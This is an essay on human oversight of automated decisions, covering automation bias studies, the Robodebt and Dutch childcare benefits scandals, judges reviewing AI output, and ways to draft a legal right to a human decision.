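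Later experiments have mostly supported his doubts. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI system, and compared how they treated equally qualified candidates of different races. With no advice or neutral advice, people chose the groups at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, people did too, up to 90 per cent of the time, even if they thought its advice was poor or unimportant. People who first took a test of unconscious associations were 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

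Professionals may not do much better. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,400 people who worked in personnel or banking in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The system either discriminated or had been designed to be fair, and participants followed both kinds of advice equally often. This isn't very surprising, because discrimination is a pattern across many decisions and a reviewer sees one file at a time.

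A field experiment on bail was more favourable to human judges. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, covers about 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance determined whether the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation. Seeing the recommendation did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. But letting the tool decide alone would have made them worse, although the New York simulation might suggest the opposite.

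Individual reviewers also differ a great deal, which an average would hide. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

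The clearest success of human review comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a call, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff could check the score against other information about the family, including what the caller had told them.

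Some of what looks like automation bias may be deference to any expert advice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and found that they were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme, described earlier, spread a claimant's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Officials had for years used tax records to find possible overpayments, but an officer would usually examine the mismatch and could ask the employer for payslips before claiming a debt. From 2015 the government shifted most of this work from officers to claimants. If claimants didn't explain the mismatch, or couldn't find payslips that were several years old, the department relied on the average.

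Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court, approving a settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and neither fair nor legal in its 2023 report. It heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

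An officer who asked for payslips would have prevented many of these false debts, so Robodebt is strong evidence for human checks. But people failed as well. The scheme went ahead even though government lawyers had advised in 2014 that it did not fit social security law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the appeals tribunal, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor stopped the scheme, which continued until late 2019, so his review helped only the claimants whose cases he heard.

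From 2013 the Dutch tax authority scored applications for childcare benefits with a self-learning model that used nationality as one of its inputs. Staff manually checked the applications it scored as riskiest. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff knew that an application had been flagged as suspicious, but nobody told them why the model had given it a high score.

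Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, assuming that 80 per cent of them were cheating. A parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill, or couldn't prove they had paid it, might have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee's 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The official estimate at the time was that about 26,000 parents were affected, but by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

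The Dutch scandal had causes beyond officials' trust in a computer. Politicians had demanded toughness after an earlier fraud, and the all-or-nothing repayments followed a reading of the law that the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. An official who ignored the score and studied the file carefully might still have ruined the family. Both schemes made people prove their innocence and gave them little help in doing so. The Dutch staff could ask for more documents, but few were in a position to question whether the suspicion had been reasonable.

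### When a person only appears to decide

A signature may reassure people that someone has considered their case when nobody has. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish between a person influencing a decision and only seeming to.

| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| A person seems to decide | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
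| The process seems automated | Faux automation | Full automation |

A skeuomorph is a design that imitates an older object, like the shutter sound on a phone camera. A chatbot that passes for a caseworker is an example of skeuomorphic humanity. So is an official who signs whatever the software recommends, because Brennan-Marquez and colleagues count people as "in the loop" only if they have meaningful discretion in particular cases. Faux automation is the reverse, as when a distant driver controls a delivery robot that seems to steer itself.

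They argue that a mismatch confuses people about what they are dealing with, which can injure their dignity and leave them without a meaningful chance to contest the decision. Citizens also can't see what has already been automated, which makes it harder for them to decide together which matters they are willing to automate.

They do not claim that an apparent reviewer is worse than none, but their argument can support that conclusion. Suppose an agency refuses two women a benefit. One learns from her letter that software decided and that she may ask for an official. The other's letter is signed by an official who approved 300 refusals that day without opening a file. The second woman has less reason to object, because she believes somebody has already weighed what she wrote. If the law protects people only from "solely" automated decisions, she may also have rights she doesn't know about.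 Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, point out that the reviewer is invisible to people like her, because no individual right lets them learn about or contact the reviewer.

A nominal check can be better than nothing, since even a careless reviewer may catch an absurd mistake, such as a bill for a million dollars. But it is worse than nothing when it replaces a remedy that would have worked. The experiments on "human-washing" suggest this is a real danger, because even a token reviewer can reassure people.

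Human review can also harm reviewers, who may take the blame when a system fails. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls workers in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* applies her idea to American laws that require a person in the process. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and warns that the law should not make reviewers scapegoats.

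### Judges as reviewers

The English judiciary now faces this problem. Its October 2026 position statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work (Legal Cheek, *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)*, 2026). Two months earlier, Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, had explained in a lecture why that may be hard. If a judge receives 1,000 decisions, he said, pressure of time and money "will inevitably lead to judicial approval of the machine's recommendations" (Legal Cheek, *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge*, 2026). Reviewing 1,000 decisions at 15 minutes each would take a judge more than six working weeks.

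Lord Sales's speech in November discussed in more detail which decisions courts might hand over to AI. *Sales* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that he called low-value civil disputes an obvious field for experiment and suggested that the parties might agree to let AI decide a particular class of case. European human rights law already lets people waive parts of the right to a fair trial if they do so freely and know what they are giving up. He also suggested that AI could make the first decision on regulatory, planning or welfare matters, with a human court to review it. Serious criminal cases, he said, were "plainly a very different matter". He had a practical reason for considering these uses, as courts are struggling with the number of claims that people are using AI to write and file.

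Consent answers much of the objection when two companies dispute an invoice, but welfare cases are harder. The Robodebt claims averaged about A$4,000 a person, a small sum for a court but a frightening one for someone on benefits. Court review also protects only those who ask for it, and most people who received a Robodebt notice never reached a tribunal.

Sales also worried about the reviewers. Lawyers learn judgment by reading cases and having their drafts criticised, and firms are giving that work to AI. The profession could end up requiring a human to check every AI judgment while removing the training people need to do so. He therefore suggested that some lawyers and judges may need to learn to research, analyse and write without AI, and that a smaller group may need much more intensive training. Tasioulas had a similar fear about judges who stop making real decisions.

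### Before, after and above the loop

In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a professor of law at Oxford, considers the different reasons for the right in Article 22, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He thinks the law should protect human agency by involving people before, after and above the loop, rather than relying on the person in it.

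He and his colleagues had already worked out what this might mean for employers who manage staff by algorithm. People before the loop are workers the employer consults while choosing and designing the system. People after the loop reconsider a decision when the worker asks. People above the loop assess the system's overall effects. At the rent support agency described earlier, tenants' advisers consulted before the launch might have mentioned frozen bank accounts. An official after the loop could have reconsidered individual refusals, and someone above the loop could have asked why so many successful appeals involved violent partners.

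This is a better way to find systematic errors than asking one officer to spot them file by file. But people in each of the new positions can fail in the same way as that officer. Someone who reconsiders decisions afterwards may also defer to the software. Robodebt had people above the loop, and they continued the scheme after lawyers had warned them.

"Failed on all counts" also seems too strong. Uber's drivers won in Amsterdam because the court could see that the company's review was token, and the hotline staff in Pennsylvania noticed wrong scores. The EU's Platform Work Directive adopted several of his team's proposals, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, yet it still requires a human to make the decision to close a worker's account. A safer conclusion is that a reviewer can't be the only protection. Lazcoz and de Hert make a similar point when they write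 that human intervention will not work without human governance.

### What real review requires

Careful review takes up the time that automation is meant to save. Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that if an organisation had enough staff to review every decision so carefully that they could justify it as their own, they could have made the decisions themselves. An agency can avoid this problem only by choosing where to focus its reviewers' time. For example, it might let software grant claims unreviewed and have people examine accusations, cuts in payments and any refusal that someone contests.

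The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the software. The hotline staff had it, but the Dutch officials didn't even know why they had been given an application. A caseworker can read a payslip or call an employer without understanding the model. She will probably use such evidence better if she forms a view before she sees the recommendation.

A reviewer's authority has to cover more than the single case. Someone who finds the same mistake ten times should be able to have the system corrected or stopped, and the agency should have to respond. Carney could cancel a debt but couldn't make the department apply his reasoning to the next claimant.

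Disagreeing with an automated decision should be no harder or riskier for reviewers than approving it. If approving a refusal takes one click and reversing it takes a written explanation and a supervisor's signature, most reviewers will learn to approve. The same will happen if managers count cases closed per hour, or if they hold reviewers personally responsible for reversals that turn out badly but never for approvals that do. An agency could require equally full reasons for approvals and reversals, and protect staff who disagree in good faith.

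Agencies can also test whether review works. Some airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. A benefits agency could similarly put 20 invented refusals, each with a clear mistake, among the 1,000 that an officer reviews in a month. Applicants have some protection if she catches 17, but if she catches only 3, the agency should stop telling people that an official has considered their case.

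## How could the value of human judgment be written as a right?

An officer who catches only 3 of 20 planted mistakes is failing the applicants whose files she reads. They can complain to a newspaper, but a court can order the agency to review their files carefully only if the law makes careful review a right rather than merely good practice.

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that someone has a right when an interest of theirs is reason enough to put another person under a duty. Some valuable things don't meet this test. Most applicants would like a cheerful official, for example, but nobody has a duty to supply one. So the interest has to be weighty, and the duty can't burden others too much. A hearing for someone accused of fraud easily meets both conditions, but one for someone refused a parking permit on a full street probably doesn't. Most cases fall between these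 two, and there the burden depends heavily on how lawmakers word the right.

### Three forms of the right

According to *The right to human decision*, governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed a right to have a human decide. The paper distinguishes three main forms: people may contest a machine's decision before a human, they may opt out of the machine in advance, or the law may exclude machines from some decisions.

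Suppose a benefits office makes 100,000 decisions a year, each of which would take an official 30 minutes. Suppose also that 5 per cent of people would contest an automated decision if they could, and that 20 per cent would opt out of automation beforehand.

| Form | Who gets a human decision | Officials' time | Value it serves best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | The 5,000 who object | 2,500 hours | Individuality and a fair hearing |
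| Opt out | The 20,000 who ask, and 4,000 of the rest who contest | 12,000 hours | Autonomy, and dignity as the person sees it |
| Exclude machines | All 100,000 | 50,000 hours | Answerability and self-government |

If an official works 1,600 hours a year, the office needs two people for the first form and more than 30 for the last. Two is probably too low, because people tend to contest difficult cases, which take longer. But even at two hours each, the contested cases would take 10,000 hours, a fifth of the time needed to decide every case by hand.

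Those hours also benefit the office, because challenges can reveal systemic errors (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), such as the missing question about frozen accounts in the earlier rent support example.

### Contesting a decision

American proposals for regulating AI have mostly relied on audits and impact assessments of whole systems, which Huq also prefers. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for an individual right as well, modelled on due process and binding on both companies and the government. An audit may show that 4 per cent of refusals are wrong, but a refused applicant still won't know whether hers is one of them.

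Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest by whether the law prescribes exact steps or sets an open standard, and by whether it covers only procedure or also defines what the person is entitled to. Existing laws include examples of all four combinations.

| | Procedure only | Procedure and entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact steps | US copyright takedowns | US credit card disputes |
| Open standard | The GDPR's right to contest | The EU's "right to be forgotten" |

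Under the copyright rules, a website removes a video when someone complains that it infringes their copyright. If the uploader objects, the video goes back up within about two weeks unless the complainant sues. Nobody at the website has to decide who is right. The credit card law gives customers more protection. It lists what counts as a billing error, allows 60 days to report one, sets the bank a deadline for resolving it, and lets the customer withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. The "right to be forgotten" lets people ask a search engine to remove results about them, and the company has to weigh their privacy against the public's interest in the information. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, but it doesn't specify how, or what they have to show to win.

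A mixture of exact rules and open standards would probably work best for the benefits office. Applicants need the office to have exact deadlines, because it can stretch "a reasonable time" almost indefinitely. But a fixed list of acceptable reasons for claiming late would again exclude the woman whose house burned down, so the official should have to apply an open standard, such as whether she had a good reason.

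The credit card law also shows that people can have a strong right to contest without a right to a human, since a bank could comply using software. A lawmaker who wants a person to consider the case has to write that into the law, and the arguments from dignity and fair hearing are reasons to do so. Contesting lets people bring facts about themselves into a decision that may have relied on statistics. Cen and Raghavan add that being able to contest gives people some agency over decisions that affect their lives.

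### Opting out

The right to contest a decision is less useful to someone who objects to a machine judging her at all, even favourably. A right to opt out lets her act on that view without having to prove that it's correct. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for vetting AI projects, links opting out to dignity. Project teams would check whether people who feel that a system threatens their dignity can turn to a human instead, and would reconsider the project if people have no such option.

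The workload is hard to predict. Each additional 1 per cent of applicants who opt out adds nearly 500 hours of work for the office, and a single news story about a faulty program could raise the share who opt out from 20 per cent to 60. The office would spend much of that time on people the software would have approved in seconds. An applicant also has to choose before she knows what the software would decide, so she can't tell whether she needs a human.

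An opt-out is a real choice only if using it leaves applicants little worse off. If an office takes one day to process an automated claim and four months to process a human one, someone with rent due on Friday will choose the software whatever she thinks of it. Officials might also suspect that people who avoid the fraud checks have something to hide. The office should therefore run the same basic checks on everyone and publish the waiting times for both routes.

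### Excluding machines

Excluding machines from a decision protects people who would never ask for a human, including those who don't know software is involved. It also protects values that don't belong only to the person judged, such as citizens' role on juries. American federal courts already protect that role to some extent, since a defendant can waive a jury only if the prosecutor and the judge agree.

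Excluding machines from decisions is also the natural way to protect answerability. When a court sends someone to prison, the public as well as the prisoner has an interest in there being a person who made the decision and can defend it. Where a statute gives officials discretion, excluding machines ensures that an official uses it in every case, even when nobody complains.

This form depends more than the others on a clear line between human and machine decisions. *The right to human decision* warns that the line is already blurred and that hybrids of humans and AI will blur it further. A strict ban might stop an official from using software to add up a claimant's wages, while a loose one would let her sign a list of refusals that the software drew up. A workable ban would let her use software to find information and do calculations but require her to reach her own conclusion before she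 sees a recommendation.

The expense of human judgment is a good reason to exclude machines from only a few decisions. If 2,000 of the office's 100,000 decisions involve suspected fraud and each takes an official three hours, deciding them by hand takes 6,000 hours. Three hours is a lot for one case, but the total is affordable, and people suspected of fraud have the most to lose.

### What else the drafter has to decide

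Whichever form they choose, drafters have to decide who holds the right. If it rests on dignity, only human beings can hold it, so a company that loses its licence to an algorithm would need another ground for a challenge, such as the rule that officials must use their discretion. Perhaps holders should not all have to act alone. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes group rights to contest AI systems. A tenants' association could then challenge the savings rule on behalf of everyone with a frozen account, including people too frightened to complain about a violent partner.

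They must also decide who owes the duty. Human rights law mainly binds states, which must respect people's rights and protect them from companies. Ordinary statutes can bind companies directly. There is some reason to ask more of the state, because a benefits claimant can't go to a rival office, while a shopper can usually find another shop. But this reason fails if every employer in a city buys the same hiring software.

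The international lawyer Yuval Shany makes the fullest proposal about which decisions should count in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025). He would cover decisions with significant consequences, such as those about immigration status, welfare, jobs, credit and medical treatment, and leave out trivial ones, such as what appears in a social media feed. He would also include recommendations that people routinely follow, which would prevent an agency from escaping the duty by calling its software an adviser. Shany also proposes a right to human contact in sensitive relationships, such as those between teacher and student or doctor and patient. This right seems to protect a different interest, since a lonely patient may want company from a nurse who makes no decisions about them. It would be clearer to keep the two rights separate.

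The drafter then has to say what the human must do and when. Requiring "human involvement" is not enough, so the law should spell out the conditions for real review described in the previous section. A hearing after the decision is tolerable if the office can correct a mistake by paying arrears, but much less so if the person will already have lost her home or her reputation.

Allowing people to waive this right makes it harder to call it a human right, because human rights are supposed to be inalienable. Shany notes that Article 22 and several similar provisions make an exception for consent, which suggests to him that their drafters had something weaker than a human right in mind. He would respect a clear preference for a machine if there are proper safeguards, but he would not accept consent as enough in criminal cases or life-and-death medical decisions. Drafters could also distinguish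 between consent given in advance and a choice made after the decision. We learn very little about what people want from a box they tick when they apply, whereas someone who has read her refusal, knows she can have an official review it and decides not to ask has made a real choice.

Shany judges exceptions by the test that applies to restrictions on most human rights. A restriction needs a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and it must be necessary and proportionate. He thinks automated tax calculations and parking tickets would pass, especially if people can appeal, but that the exceptions in Article 22 are too broad. The test leaves a lot to judges, but unlike a blanket exception for anything authorised by statute, it requires the office to explain why it can't spare 2,500 hours.

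If a right to a human decision protects more than accuracy, its remedy can't depend on proving a loss. Catherine Taylor lost in court because the housing authority had approved her and she couldn't show any damage. Someone with a right to a human decision would face the same difficulty whenever the software was correct. The obvious remedy is for a person to decide the case afresh.

### Does it have to be a new human right?

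A statute can settle all of this, but a later parliament can repeal it, so some lawyers want to put the right into international human rights law. Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, looked at how earlier proposed rights won acceptance and found three kinds of justification: moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. He describes these tests as mostly descriptive. Passing them would show that a proposed right resembles those that states have accepted before, but not that it is a good idea.

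In a December 2023 blog post, *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany judged the right to be well on its way to recognition. It does best on the moral test, since its supporters appeal to dignity, due process, equality and political participation, all of which human rights law already protects. Shany says the analysis of the problem should weigh costs against benefits, but he mainly reports concern about how fast AI is spreading and how uncertain its effects are. That concern may be a reason to act, but a poor country would also want to know about the 50,000 hours before it committed to the right.

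He found that lawmakers had seldom claimed broad political support, but he expected this to change. China and several American states had adopted versions of the right, and an African Union treaty containing one had come into force that June. But he acknowledged that some of these laws ban certain decisions, some let people opt out, and others only allow an appeal. Governments that use the same name for a right may still disagree about whether it requires 2,500 hours or 50,000.

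By 2025 Shany was more cautious about how to proceed. Most of the experts he consulted thought a global treaty was unlikely, and many preferred to start with a non-binding declaration. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was also non-binding, and binding treaties followed in 1966.

Elena Abrusci and Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott doubt that a new human right is needed. They argue that data protection, anti-discrimination and human rights law already cover the harms, and that governments should enforce those laws. Negotiating a new right takes time and money, and lawyers may then need decades to work out what it means. They would make impact assessments, human supervision and complaints procedures compulsory, overseen by a public body with the resources to check compliance. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Abrusci (2023) also describe the necessity of a new right as "questionable" in the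 title of a journal article.

The case against a new right is persuasive for biased or unlawful decisions. If a hiring program marks women down, the rejected applicant needs someone to enforce discrimination law, and a new right would add little. The case is weaker when a decision is accurate, unbiased and well explained, but no person has considered it. Shany thinks existing human rights law helps in such cases only in limited settings, such as court proceedings or humiliating treatment. And a compulsory complaints procedure with human supervision would be nearly the same as a right to contest.

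Enforcement is also difficult. Mia Leslie reports that people in Britain who try to use the existing safeguards routinely can't, often because they can't find out what part automation played in their case. This counts against relying on existing law, but a new right by itself could fail for the same reason, since claimants can't use either one if they don't know that software refused them.

### Vos and the European Convention

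Sir Geoffrey Vos (2024), in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, asked whether AI calls for revisiting the postwar European Convention on Human Rights. He thought a stronger version of Article 22 of the GDPR would fail because an official could still approve a long list of machine-prepared decisions. He expected a consent requirement to fail too, because companies would collect consent as routinely as they do for cookies. As a starting point for debate, he suggested a right to "material human consideration" of decisions that require empathy or emotional intelligence, such as taking a child from its parents or switching off life support. He put calculations of pensions and benefits at the other extreme.

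The word "material" is useful because it rules out the signed list. Empathy is a less reliable trigger, as Vos himself partly concedes. Nearly every benefit decision looks like arithmetic until something unusual happens, such as a claimant's house burning down. An accusation of fraud may not call for much empathy if the question is whether a payslip is genuine, yet the accused has a strong claim to be heard by a person. A better test would be how serious the consequences are and whether the decision accuses someone of wrongdoing. An office can usually tell both in advance.

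In a speech at Durham University, Vos (2025) said he had been too sure that people would never accept machines making emotional decisions, and that some might prefer to take the emotion out of a child custody dispute. Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a fair hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal". Vos thinks a machine probably can't be one, partly because it can't feel mercy or sympathy, though he sees arguments on both sides.

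If Vos is right, the Convention already contains a fairly strong right to contest. The European Court of Human Rights lets officials make the first decision on many civil matters, including many benefits, as long as a proper court can review it. On Vos's reading, a human judge would have to be in charge of that court. But the Court has held that Article 6 does not apply to deportation, where people arguably need a human most. Article 6 also doesn't stop a judge from adopting a machine's advice to avoid days of checking, which is the danger that worries Vos most. A protocol could fill both gaps for the states that ratified it. Amending the Convention would require all 46 members to agree, and Shany's experts were only slightly more hopeful about regional agreements than about a global one.

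### Who gets the human attention

A right that people have to claim tends to help those who are good at claiming. Suppose half of the benefits office's applicants have an adviser or write confidently, and 8 per cent of them contest their decisions, while only 2 per cent of the other half do. The overall rate is still 5 per cent, but the first group gets 2,000 of the 2,500 hours. If the software makes more mistakes about people with complicated lives, most of the hours may go to those who need them least.

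In *Analog Privilege*, Lévesque (2024) defines analog privilege as the unearned ability to bypass AI and get personal treatment from a human. In one of her examples, software flags poor families for possible child mistreatment when they seek publicly funded mental health care, but families who pay a private therapist for the same condition never enter the data. She also finds that people with money hire human lawyers while others make do with cheap legal software, and that well-known social media users get human review while ordinary users' posts disappear without it. An opt-out from automated decisions could make these inequalities worse, particularly if a company charged for it.

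But requiring a human to decide every case can also hurt the poor. Suppose the benefits office has ten officials and the law requires them to decide all 100,000 claims. They can decide 32,000 a year, so 68,000 people are still waiting at the end of the first year, and the last of them will wait about two years more. That delay is hardest on people without savings. Vos suggests that injured people might well prefer to let AI calculate their compensation straight away rather than wait two years for a judge to reach a similar figure, especially if they could still appeal to the judge.

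Lévesque's distinction between beneficial and harmful systems suggests a way to limit both risks. People can be disadvantaged by being left out of a helpful system or trapped in a harmful one. The office can let software approve claims, so that successful applicants don't have to wait for an official, and reserve its officials for refusals and accusations. Officials can also review a random sample of uncontested refusals, which would show whether applicants who don't contest them are losing out.

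### One possible wording

For public benefits, a statute could combine a narrow exclusion with a right to contest:

1. No authority may cut a payment, claim a debt or impose a penalty because it suspects someone of wrongdoing until an official has heard that person's answer and decided the matter.
2. Anyone who receives any other automated refusal or reduction may have an official decide the case afresh, free of charge and within 30 days.
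3. Until the official decides, the authority must continue any payment it was already making.
4. The official must consider what the person says and may change the result. An official who finds a mistake may require the authority to look for it in other cases.
5. If the authority misses the deadline, it must pay the claim until an official decides.

If 2,000 suspected frauds took three hours each, and 5 per cent of the other 98,000 decisions were contested and took half an hour each, the total would be 8,450 hours, about a sixth of the time needed to decide everything by hand. Continued payments would encourage some hopeless challenges, but even if challenges doubled, the total would be 10,900 hours. The fifth rule would sometimes pay people who don't qualify, but the authority could avoid that by hiring enough officials.

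The same wording wouldn't work for jobs. There is no payment to continue, and after 30 days the employer has usually hired someone else. A right for job applicants would have to require that a human look at contested rejections before the employer fills the post, which might mean a deadline of a few days and a much shorter review.
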